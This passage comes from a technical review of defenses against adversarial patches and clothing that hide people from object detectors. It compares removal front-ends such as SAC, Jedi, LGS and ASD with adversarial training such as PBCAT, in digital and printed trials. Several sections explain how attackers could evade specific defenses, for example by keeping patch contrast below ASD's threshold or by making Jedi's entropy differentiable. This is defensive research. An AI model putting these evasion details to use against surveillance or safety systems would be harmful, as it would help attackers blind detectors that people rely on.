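There is a better argument for Jedi and Zmask. Zheng and colleagues point out that Jedi detects patches by their high entropy and Zmask by the excessive activity they cause inside the network. If a patch needs these properties to disturb a detector, suppressing them to evade the defense also makes the patch harmless. This would hold however well the attacker optimized, so the argument doesn't depend on bad gradients.

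To state the claim precisely, let *c*(*P*) be the strength of the cue in patch *P*, and let *t* be the level at which the defense reacts. The damage still open to an attacker who stays below that level is

$$D(t)=\max_{c(P)\le t}\ \big[\text{AP without a patch}-\text{AP with }P\big]$$

The cue protects the detector if *D*(*t*) is small at a *t* high enough to leave ordinary scenes alone.

A patch does not need steep edges to work. The patches of Thys and colleagues work despite a penalty on abrupt changes between pixels, and Zheng and colleagues likewise found LGS easy to bypass with a smoother patch.

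The evidence on entropy is mixed. In the test by Tarchoun and colleagues, limiting a patch's entropy made it nearly harmless to a classifier, but some naturalistic patches reduce the accuracy of object detectors and still escape Jedi. These patches are weaker than abstract ones, so hiding the high entropy does seem to weaken the attack. But they still lower the scores of the benchmark's undefended detectors by about 20 points, which means the detectors miss many people.

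EPGF also uses entropy, and it recovered only 10% of the loss in Li and colleagues' test. Its other map may explain the poor result, since an attacker can manipulate the regions that influence a network's output. Either way, using entropy isn't enough to make a front-end robust.

Jedi's own 64.4 fits the idea that patches need high entropy, but it would also fit a weak attack. Li and colleagues ran Jedi in Matlab, while attackers normally compute gradients with deep-learning software that can't see inside a separate Matlab program. Unless they rebuilt Jedi for the attack, they had to use a substitute for the entire front-end. A stronger test would replace Jedi's count of exact pixel values with a smooth one,

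$$p_v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x_i-v)$$

where *n* is the number of pixels in the window, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the value of pixel *i*, and *K* is a narrow bump that gives partial credit to nearby values. The entropy then has a gradient that moves each pixel toward values that are already common in the window. The optimizer could lower entropy and attack the detector in the same step, instead of alternating between the two as Tarchoun and colleagues did. If patches found this way still failed against Jedi, that would be much stronger evidence that entropy is a cue they can't avoid.

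## Trials with printed patches and adversarial clothing

Almost all the scores so far come from patches pasted into image files. A real attacker has to print the patch and carry it in front of a camera, where distance, angle and light usually weaken it. These conditions also change how the patch appears in the localizer's input, so a defense's score on digital patches may be higher or lower than its score on printed ones.

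### How printing and filming change the patch

Suppose a camera has a focal length of *f* pixels. A patch of width *W*, at distance *Z* and turned sideways by an angle θ, then appears in the image with a width of about

$$w\approx\frac{f\,W\cos\theta}{Z}$$

With a focal length of *f* = 1,000 pixels, a 40 cm board like the one Thys and colleagues filmed is 133 pixels wide at 3 m and 44 at 9 m. Turning the board by 60° halves these widths. If the attacker optimized the pattern at 300 × 300 pixels, each camera pixel at 9 m averages about 46 pattern pixels. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this averaging weakens the attack by mixing neighboring colors and smoothing away the fine pattern.

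*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested how rotation, brightness and colored light affect printed patches in one indoor scene with six objects. The main patch was designed to suppress YOLOv3's detections across the whole scene. It kept working when tilted up to about 40° around two axes but stopped working when turned more than 20° around the third. Dim light made little difference. Overexposure made the printed patch harmless, while a digital copy kept working at every simulated brightness. Under a colored lamp, mAP was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation, so the simulation greatly overstated the damage.

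Liu and colleagues expect printed patches to be harder to segment because their shape and appearance vary with the viewing angle and the light. For example, SAC's shape completion assumes that patches are upright squares. Blurring also removes some of the steep edges that LGS uses to locate patches.

A patch has to be bold to survive printing, which may make it easier to find. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested this by training a Faster R-CNN on digitally pasted patches and running it on photographs of printed ones. The detector found the printed patches with an AP50 of 94.3, and a version trained on random-noise patches scored 93.6. Shape, color and texture therefore seem to be enough to spot these patches, whether or not they are adversarial. The most confident false alarms were mostly colorful, textured objects, which fits this explanation.

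Both of those detectors also learned to recognize ordinary objects. Without that training, their scores fell to 73.9 and 47.8. Wu and colleagues suggested the opposite about Ad-YOLO, that learning ordinary classes makes it harder to learn what patches look like.

### SAC on APRICOT

APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Each patch is meant to make one of three detectors report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places. The patches are 10 inches across and typically cover about 2% of the picture.

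At that size the attack is weak. This table gives the targeted success rate, the share of images in which the detector reported the intended object at the patch, for patches tested on the detector they were made for:

| Detector | Digital, all sizes | Printed, all sizes | Digital, under 10% of image | Printed, under 10% of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
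| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

Much of the apparent loss in attack success from printing is due to the patches' smaller size in the image. The patch covers less than 10% of the image in about 94% of the photographs, compared with about a third of the digital tests. Among these small patches, those made for Faster R-CNN succeeded more often in print than digitally.

APRICOT came with only a bounding box around each patch, so Liu and colleagues had annotators outline the patches pixel by pixel and published the result as APRICOT-Mask. They trained a larger version of SAC's segmenter on 742 photos from APRICOT's test set and used another 131 for validation. They then evaluated the defense on the 138-photo development set, which shows six other patches. SAC reduced the targeted success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%.

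The attack succeeded in 11 photographs without the defense and in 3 with it. It failed in the other 127 even without a defense, partly because Liu and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN that was not among the three models APRICOT's patches were made for. The improvement is probably real, but it rests on a few photographs of six patches. SAC had also been trained on photographs of patches from the same attack, printed in the same way.

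Jing and colleagues report an attack success rate of 2.27% with PAD, which was not trained on patches. Jedi also lowered the success rate, but without locating the patches, which they attribute to the resizing in its autoencoder. If so, the attack is a weak test of patch localization, because resizing the image can defeat it.

The attack success rate also doesn't measure the harm a defense does elsewhere in the picture. APRICOT has no labels for ordinary objects, so testers can't count how many of them a defense erased. A defense that blacked out every photograph would score 0%, the best possible result. This matters for SAC, because Jing and colleagues show it masking most of a patch along with many harmless regions.

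Counting false objects of any class gives much higher attack success rates. By this looser measure, Ma and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded 24.8% of the time against their own defense, DisPatch. Some of those detections have little to do with the attack, though. Braunegg and colleagues found that detectors often classified square patches as televisions or kites and round ones as doughnuts or frisbees.

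### The APDE trial

Zheng and colleagues supplemented their digital benchmark with a broader physical test of patches that hide people. They printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, five light levels, and angles from −90° to 90°. The patches, distances and light levels alone make 450 combinations, so 540 frames could not cover all of them at every angle.

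The attacks weakened with distance. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, AP rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 m. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and improved the defended detectors' scores. The defenses did worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

A patch does less damage when seen from the side, so the detector finds more people at that angle even if the front-end does nothing. The gain over the undefended detector at the same angle is therefore a better measure of the defense than the number of people detected.

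Zheng and colleagues conclude that defenses that do well in digital tests generally also work against printed patches, and they show LGS and NAPGuard removing such patches. PAD, the exception, was among the best defenses in the digital tests, but many others outperformed it in the printed ones. It still found the patches, but it often misidentified people as patches and masked them too.

The likely explanation is that PAD's compression cue is weaker for printed patches, but PAD still keeps the highest fifth of its suspicion map. More of that fifth can then fall on the person holding the patch, so PAD may blacken the whole person.

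Jing and colleagues also tested PAD on nine printed patches filmed in five scenes. In their results, SAC's precision-recall curve coincides with the undefended detector's, so SAC gave no measurable protection. The test may overstate the benefit of the defenses that did change the result, because the researchers kept a subset of images in which the attack succeeded relatively often. Choosing images where the undefended detector fails favors any defense that alters the picture, since some borderline failures will become successes by chance.

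### One set of clothes against nine defenses

Zhang and colleagues tested a printed shirt and trousers covered in an adversarial texture and reported that this single set of clothes broke nine defenses. Five of them (LGS, SAC, Jedi, NAPGuard and IDBD) mask or suppress suspicious parts of the image. IDBD combines entropy with a test for steep edges. The other four are an adversarially trained detector; FNC and APE, which limit unusual activity inside the network; and UDF, which adds a trained frame to the image.

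Zhang and colleagues filmed two actors turning in a circle and measured the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the person. The table compares two kinds of clothes. The researchers optimized the first against the undefended detector, and the second, named in the title, jointly against the undefended detector, the adversarially trained detector and the detector with FNC.

| Defense | Success rate, clothes for the undefended detector | Success rate, clothes for three models |
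|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 98.44% |
| APE | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 81.25% |

The paper's title is accurate, but the attack was adaptive for only two of the nine defenses. Zhang and colleagues did not optimize the clothes against any of the five that mask or suppress parts of the image. An attack aimed at one of those five could presumably do more damage, although the clothes already defeat SAC and NAPGuard almost completely.

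Those two have exactly the same success rates as the undefended detector, including on two further sets of clothes that Zhang and colleagues made to attack individual defended models, so they evidently masked nothing that affected detection. But on simulated clothes with a harmless random texture, SAC lowered person AP from 88.52 to 48.46, presumably by masking the clothes.

LGS and IDBD worked much better than SAC against the clothes made for the undefended detector, and with either one the detector found the person in about three quarters of the frames. Most of that protection disappeared against the jointly optimized clothes, even though neither defense was used in the optimization. Perhaps a texture that also fools an adversarially trained detector depends less on the fine detail that LGS and IDBD detect.

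Jedi sometimes increased the attack's success rate. On the clothes optimized against FNC alone, the rate rose from 78.12% to 96.88%, possibly because Jedi painted over part of the wearer. Any removal defense runs this risk when the adversarial texture covers a full outfit.

Small differences in the table mean little. Every rate is a multiple of 1/128, which would fit 64 frames for each of the two actors, and neighboring video frames look much alike. The gap between 96% and 28% is too large to dismiss in this way, but it still comes from only two young actors of similar height, between 178 and 188 cm.

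### False alarms, viewing conditions and the worst case

Researchers can find false alarms by photographing real scenes without a patch as well as with one. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) did this in 14 situations, using a printed patch, to test a defense that raises an alert when it detects an attack. It traced false alerts to complex backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues report no physical results for ordinary clothes, so their trial doesn't measure how often the defenses would hide a person who isn't attacking the detector.

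Viewing conditions are harder to cover. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that a finite set of photographs misses some of them, because the effect of a fixed patch depends on the camera's path, the target's pose and the surroundings. It proposes reconstructing a real scene digitally and varying these factors while keeping the patch the same. That would allow many more viewpoints than a phone camera, though Schack and colleagues' test with a colored lamp shows that simulated light can be misleading.

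Results from one setting may also not apply to another. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) placed printed patches in a desert, tested them on detectors for aerial and satellite images, and found them entirely ineffective, so any front-end would have appeared secure in that test.

None of these trials measures worst-case robustness for removal, because none used a printed patch or garment optimized against the removal front-end under test. The same is true of the printed patches in Ad-YOLO's four pairs of pictures. A high attack success rate, such as the 96% against SAC, shows that the defense can fail badly in the real world, but a low rate may only mean that nobody has yet printed a pattern that defeats it.

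Averages over viewing conditions also overstate how well the defenses work, since an attacker can often choose how to approach a camera. In the clothing trial, the side view was the easiest for most defenses because it shows less of the texture. From the front, the clothes hid the wearer more than 80% of the time against every defense. The remaining protection depends on the use. An intruder alarm that requires only one detection may still go off, while a car approaching a pedestrian has less time to capture a good frame.

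## Removal front-ends compared with adversarial training of the detector

With adversarial training, the detector learns to find people while the adversarial pattern is still visible, so there is no need to blank out most of a person wearing adversarial clothing. Three patch-finding defenses beat adversarial training by wide margins in the papers that introduced them. But those papers used a weak form of adversarial training, and in 2025 a better version outscored every front-end it was tested against in the paper that introduced it. Work from 2026 suggests that combining a front-end with an adversarially trained detector can work better than using either alone.

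### How the designers tested adversarial training

The designers of Ad-YOLO, SAC and PatchZero each compared their defense with an adversarially trained version of the same detector. These are the scores under attacks with full access to the defended system:

| Defense | Score and images | Undefended | Adversarial training | Designers' own defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO | Person AP, Inria | 33.93 | 56.38 to 61.65 | 80.31 |
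| SAC | mAP at IoU 0.5, COCO, 100 × 100 patch | 14.4 | 18.6 | 44.0 |
| PatchZero | AP over IoU 0.5 to 0.95, Pascal VOC | 6.5 | 16.8 | 35.1 |

To compare SAC with adversarial training, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary Faster R-CNN for ten epochs (passes through the training set) on images attacked with 30 PGD steps. Each epoch on COCO took 32 hours on ten GPUs, so training took more than 13 days. The detector's mAP rose by 4.2 points under attack but fell by 8.8 on clean images, from 49.0 to 40.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or better settings might have helped, but say they lacked the computing resources to try. They did tune SAC's shape completion under adaptive attack, so the two defenses were not tuned equally.

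Xu and colleagues describe their adversarial training baseline in a single sentence, as ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. They add that PatchZero outperformed the baselines even though the baselines faced a "much weaker" attack aimed only at the detector. The attack was weaker for JPEG compression, another of their baselines, but not for adversarial training, because an adversarially trained detector has no front-end and an attack on the detector is already an attack on the whole system.

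Adversarial training worked much better on a classifier. On the aerial photographs of RESISC-45, it raised accuracy under a PGD patch from 3.0% to 71.8%, not far below PatchZero's 81.2% under adaptive attack. It also lowered clean accuracy by nine percentage points. The gap between the two defenses is much larger on Pascal VOC, which may be because the training recipe suits classifiers better than detectors.

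Ji and colleagues compared Ad-YOLO with the models *M*₁ to *M*₃, which they had trained while collecting patches for it. They argue that Ad-YOLO also takes less compute, because it needs only one ordinary training run once the patches exist. But making the patches required training *M*₀ to *M*₃, at 16 GPU-days each, and running 20 attacks, at about one GPU-day each. Including its own training run, Ad-YOLO took about 100 GPU-days, while *M*₃ was ready after fewer than 80.

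### Stored patches protect mainly against themselves

Ji and colleagues trained *M*₁ to *M*₃ on stored patches instead of generating new ones at every step. A detector can adapt to a fixed set of patches without becoming much harder to attack.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, retrained YOLOv5 on COCO images, half of which carried one of 50 stored patches. Before retraining, such patches hid 62.1% of objects. Afterward, the training patches hid 16.2%, but new patches made against the retrained model hid 58.8%.

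The retrained model also scored higher on images with the stored patches (0.755 mAP) than on clean images (0.468). Patches shouldn't make objects easier to find, so the model may have learned to treat a patch as a sign that an object is there. Squares of random noise had the same effect, which fits this explanation.

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made patches against YOLOv10, retrained it on them, made "second-order" patches against the retrained detector, and continued this way for several rounds. They tested each detector on patches it hadn't trained on. A gray square in place of the patch lowered person AP from 0.59 to 0.52 through occlusion alone. When they trained each round's detector on only the latest patch, new patches lowered its AP by another 0.10 on average.

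Keeping the patches from all earlier rounds made the later detectors stronger but restored only part of the lost accuracy. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because their detectors trained on at most 15 stored patches and never on one made against their current weights. The training patches also measured 75% to 90% of the shorter side of a person's box, while the test patches measured 50%. Bayer and colleagues caution that such mismatches may have affected the results.

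Second-order patches from detectors trained on only the latest patches were also more effective than first-order patches against 21 ordinary YOLO detectors. They could therefore be useful for testing or training a front-end, but Bayer and colleagues did not try this.

### How PBCAT trains a detector

Li and colleagues developed PBCAT (Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training) to generate new attacks throughout training with a manageable amount of computation. They start with a robust backbone, in which the layers that extract image features have already been adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs with faint noise. They then train the whole detector on COCO.

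For each labeled object, PBCAT adds a patch half of the time. It places the patch at random near the center of the object's box, because a fixed position would reveal where the box is. Each side of the patch is √2/5 (about 0.28) times the length of the box's diagonal.

PBCAT then divides the patch into an 8 × 8 grid of sub-patches and keeps the 32 whose pixels most strongly affect the detector's loss. For a box 100 pixels wide and 240 high, the patch is about 74 pixels on a side. The 32 sub-patches cover 2,704 pixels, the same area as the standard 52 × 52 test patch, but spread over a region twice as large.

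Finally, PBCAT adds faint noise to the whole image. If *K* is 1 on the sub-patches it kept and 0 elsewhere, the training image is

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+K\odot\delta_p+\delta_g,\qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty\le\tfrac{64}{255},\quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le\tfrac{4}{255}$$

Here δ<sub>p</sub> is the patch and δ<sub>g</sub> is the noise. The patch can change each pixel by at most a quarter of the full range, so the detector is trained on patches that only tint the image, although it later encounters opaque ones.

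The noise is meant to prepare the detector for patterns that cover a whole garment. Li and colleagues found that training on larger patches, a more direct approach, worked badly. They suspect that a strong pattern over so much of an object destroys the information the detector needs, while faint noise leaves the object visible.

To save time, PBCAT computes the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels and the detector's weights in a single backward pass. It uses the pixel gradients to strengthen the patch and the noise, and the weight gradients to update the detector. It repeats this eight times on each batch of images, and makes one eighth as many passes through the dataset to compensate.

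Earlier methods for classifiers were much more expensive to adapt. One of them, AT-LO, tries several nearby positions for the patch at each attack step. Li and colleagues estimate its cost on a detector, in passes through the network, as

$$n\times k\times(1+t)$$

where *n* is the number of objects, *k* the number of attack steps and *t* the number of positions tried at each step. With five objects, ten steps and four positions, each training update takes 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 passes, and PBCAT needs one. Some of that advantage comes from reusing gradients, which AT-LO could in principle do too. That would remove the factor *k* and leave 25 passes.

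In practice, PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN on eight GPUs.

### PBCAT's scores on patches and clothing

Li and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN against AdvPatch on Inria photographs and against two adversarial clothing textures. AdvTexture is the repeating pattern by Hu and colleagues, and AdvCaT imitates camouflage. They rendered the textures on the clothes of a 3D person in front of photographs of real scenes. The table gives AP50 for the person class, with each attack optimized against the detector under test. MTD and AdvOD are older methods that train only on faint noise, and AdvOD also starts from a robust backbone.

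| Training | Clean, Inria | AdvPatch | Clean, rendered | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

On AdvPatch, PBCAT scored 13 points higher than Jedi, the best front-end in the same tests. The difference was far larger on clothing, where the best front-end, LGS, scored 3.9 and 4.3 on the two textures, and PatchZero scored 0.0 and 0.2.

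AdvOD was trained without patches, yet it scored within a point of SAC on AdvPatch and far above every front-end on the textures.

The attacks on PBCAT seem to have worked properly. Li and colleagues trained three detectors with PBCAT and tested each against AdvPatch patches made for all three. Each detector did worst against the patch made for it. Faster R-CNN, for example, scored 77.6 against its own patch and 80.7 and 83.1 against the other two. The attack on Ad-YOLO failed a similar check, since older patches hurt the detector more than the one designed to defeat it.

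The size of PBCAT's advantage depends on the detector:

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (one-stage) | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | AdvOD | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR (transformer-based) | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| | AdvOD | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

On FCOS, PBCAT beat ordinary training by only four points on AdvPatch, and AdvOD did much worse than ordinary training. AdvTexture still hid most people from DN-DETR.

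Scores on everyday objects are also much lower than those on pedestrians. With a small PGD patch in every box on COCO, AP50 averaged over all 80 classes was 18.4 with ordinary training, 30.7 with AdvOD and 37.8 with PBCAT. Li and colleagues report scores on unpatched images only for people, so it is unclear how much PBCAT lowers accuracy on unpatched COCO images overall. The adversarially trained baseline in the SAC paper lost nearly nine points on unpatched COCO images.

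### Why training on patches alone did so little

Li and colleagues also trained versions of Faster R-CNN with parts of PBCAT missing:

| Training images contain | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected sub-patches and faint noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

(They give 63.3 for PBCAT on AdvTexture here and 60.2 in their main results, without explaining the difference.)

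When trained adversarially on square patches alone, the detector scored 35.4 on AdvPatch, below the 37.3 of a detector with ordinary training. This helps explain the earlier conclusions, since the baselines for SAC, PatchZero and Ad-YOLO were also trained on patches without faint noise. Their low scores probably reflect that training method accurately, but they are weak evidence of what adversarial training can achieve.

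Adding square patches to AdvOD's noise training seems to help against patches, where AdvOD scored 56.1 and the combination scored 72.8. But it seems to hurt against clothing, where the combination scored lower than AdvOD on both textures. PBCAT's large gains on clothing appear only when it selects sub-patches by their gradients. When it kept a random half of them instead, it scored 14.2 on AdvTexture.

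The texture scores are also sensitive to other settings. On AdvTexture, PBCAT scored 43.7 when it kept 30% of the sub-patches and 19.0 when it kept 70%. Li and colleagues don't mention using separate attacks to choose these settings, so they may have used the three attacks in the main results. If so, PBCAT would probably do somewhat worse against a texture not used in the tuning.

### What a front-end still offers

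PBCAT requires a new training run for every detector, while an operator can move a front-end such as SAC between detectors unchanged. A front-end's mask can also serve as an alarm, whereas an adversarially trained detector that finds a person does not indicate whether the person is wearing a patch.

Adversarial training also depends on a robust backbone. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO detectors, which are among the most widely used, because no robust YOLO backbone was available. They expect PBCAT to work on YOLO if someone trains such a backbone.

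*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* shows how hard adversarial training of a detector can be. The paper applies AdvOD's recipe to YOLOv8 and finds that the original backbone forces a severe trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. With the backbone replaced by ResNet-50, for which a robust version exists, the detector's AP50 on clean Inria images was still only 66.25, compared with 95.96 for Faster R-CNN trained the same way. A 30-point loss on clean images would rule out most uses, and most front-ends reduce clean accuracy far less.

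Adversarial training adds no running time once the detector is trained, while removal front-ends add anywhere from tens of milliseconds to half a minute per image.

Li and colleagues ran the comparison with front-ends themselves, to promote their own method. The spectral paper reports nearly identical scores for the front-ends, but it isn't an independent check because it comes from the same laboratory, as do both texture attacks. The near-zero scores on clothing are still believable, since none of these front-ends was designed for patterns that cover a whole person.

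Adversarial training doesn't reliably stop adversarial clothing either. In the spectral paper's tests, AdvOD had an AP50 of 99 and 100 on videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, which were made to fool an ordinary Faster R-CNN. But in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, clothes designed partly to fool an adversarially trained detector hid the wearer from it in 65% of frames.

### Using a front-end and a robust detector together

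An operator who can retrain the detector can also put a removal front-end before it, but whether this helps depends on whether one patch can defeat both. The spectral paper tests this combination by placing a new front-end, ASD (Adversarial Spectrum Defense), before a detector trained with AdvOD.

ASD looks for strong contrast at several scales. It divides a grayscale copy of the image into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, and computes three differences:

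$$u=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\qquad v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\qquad w=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

The values $u$, $v$ and $w$ measure left-right, top-bottom and diagonal contrast, and the block's overall strength is $\sqrt{u^2+v^2+w^2}$. ASD smooths the strengths over neighboring blocks and marks blocks whose smoothed strength exceeds 0.17, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. It then replaces each block with (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)/2 and repeats the process on the smaller image with twice the threshold to detect coarser patterns. It blurs every marked region before running the detector. The full version runs the detector four times, with zero to three levels of this analysis, and merges the boxes.

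For example, ASD marks a checkerboard of 0.9 and 0.1, which has a strength of 0.8, but not one of 0.55 and 0.45, which has a strength of 0.1. An attacker can exploit this by keeping all the patch's pixels between 0.415 and 0.585, so that the strength inside the patch can't exceed 0.17 and stays within the limit at the coarser levels too.

With an ordinary detector, this washed-out patch was the most damaging of three adaptive attacks and cut AP50 to 58.78. It did little harm with an AdvOD detector, where AP50 was 92.71. The most damaging attack on the combined system added to its loss a penalty for strong contrast and left AP50 at 88.00.

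| Defense for Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99 | 0.21 |
| ASD | 58.78 | 15.86 |
| AdvOD | 55.46 | 29.08 |
| ASD and AdvOD | 88.00 | 70.08 |

On AdvPatch, ASD alone adds 22 points and AdvOD alone adds 18, but together they add 51. The paper's explanation is that the two defenses complement each other. Patches made against the AdvOD detector had more contrast than those made against the ordinary detector, which makes them easier for ASD to find. Patches with too little contrast for ASD to detect were too weak to fool AdvOD.

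The paper also offers a proof for this division of labor, but it proves the converse of what is required. It shows that if a patch changes every pixel by at most ε, the strength of that change at level *i* is at most 2<sup>*i*</sup>ε. Justifying the division would require showing that a patch with low contrast must be a small change to the image. A plain black square is a counterexample, since it has no internal contrast but can change every pixel it covers by a large amount. Only the measured scores therefore support combining the two.

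Other front-ends combined less well with AdvOD. These are their AP50 scores under adaptive attack. AdvTshirt is a larger patch that bends with the fabric of a shirt.

| Front-end before AdvOD | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| SAC | 55.46 | 9.01 | 26.05 | 40.98 |
| LGS | 63.27 | 35.41 | 44.63 | 44.10 |
| Jedi | 72.04 | 30.17 | 28.59 | 40.65 |
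| NAPGuard | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 | 41.31 |
| ASD | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Like ASD, NAPGuard benefits from being paired with AdvOD, the adversarially trained detector. It adds 27 points on AdvPatch with AdvOD, compared with 10 with an ordinary detector. SAC adds nothing to AdvOD, and on AdvTshirt the combination is weaker than SAC with an ordinary detector, scoring 9.01 instead of 35.53. This is possibly because patches made against AdvOD don't look like the noisy ones used to train SAC.

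Combining a removal front-end with adversarial training was also less useful on YOLOv8. AdvOD alone averaged 47.66 over the four attacks. Adding ASD raised this to 57.81 and adding LGS raised it to 53.14, but adding SAC, Jedi or NAPGuard lowered it.

ASD with AdvOD scored about ten points higher than PBCAT on both AdvPatch and AdvTexture, and slightly lower on AdvCaT. The two papers report almost the same scores for the undefended Faster R-CNN, so their tests were probably similar enough to compare. Clean AP50 on Inria was 96.12 with ASD and AdvOD, and mAP on COCO fell from 37.4 to 34.9. The four detector runs raised the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds. The spectral paper doesn't test ASD with PBCAT, a combination that might do better still.

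However, ASD's scores are less certain than PBCAT's because ASD uses a hard threshold to decide what to blur. The direct attack in the ASD paper passes gradients through the blur, but the paper mentions no substitute gradient for the threshold. The attack that penalizes contrast used only one penalty weight. SAC's designers attacked its thresholds more thoroughly, and its scores still fell in later tests.
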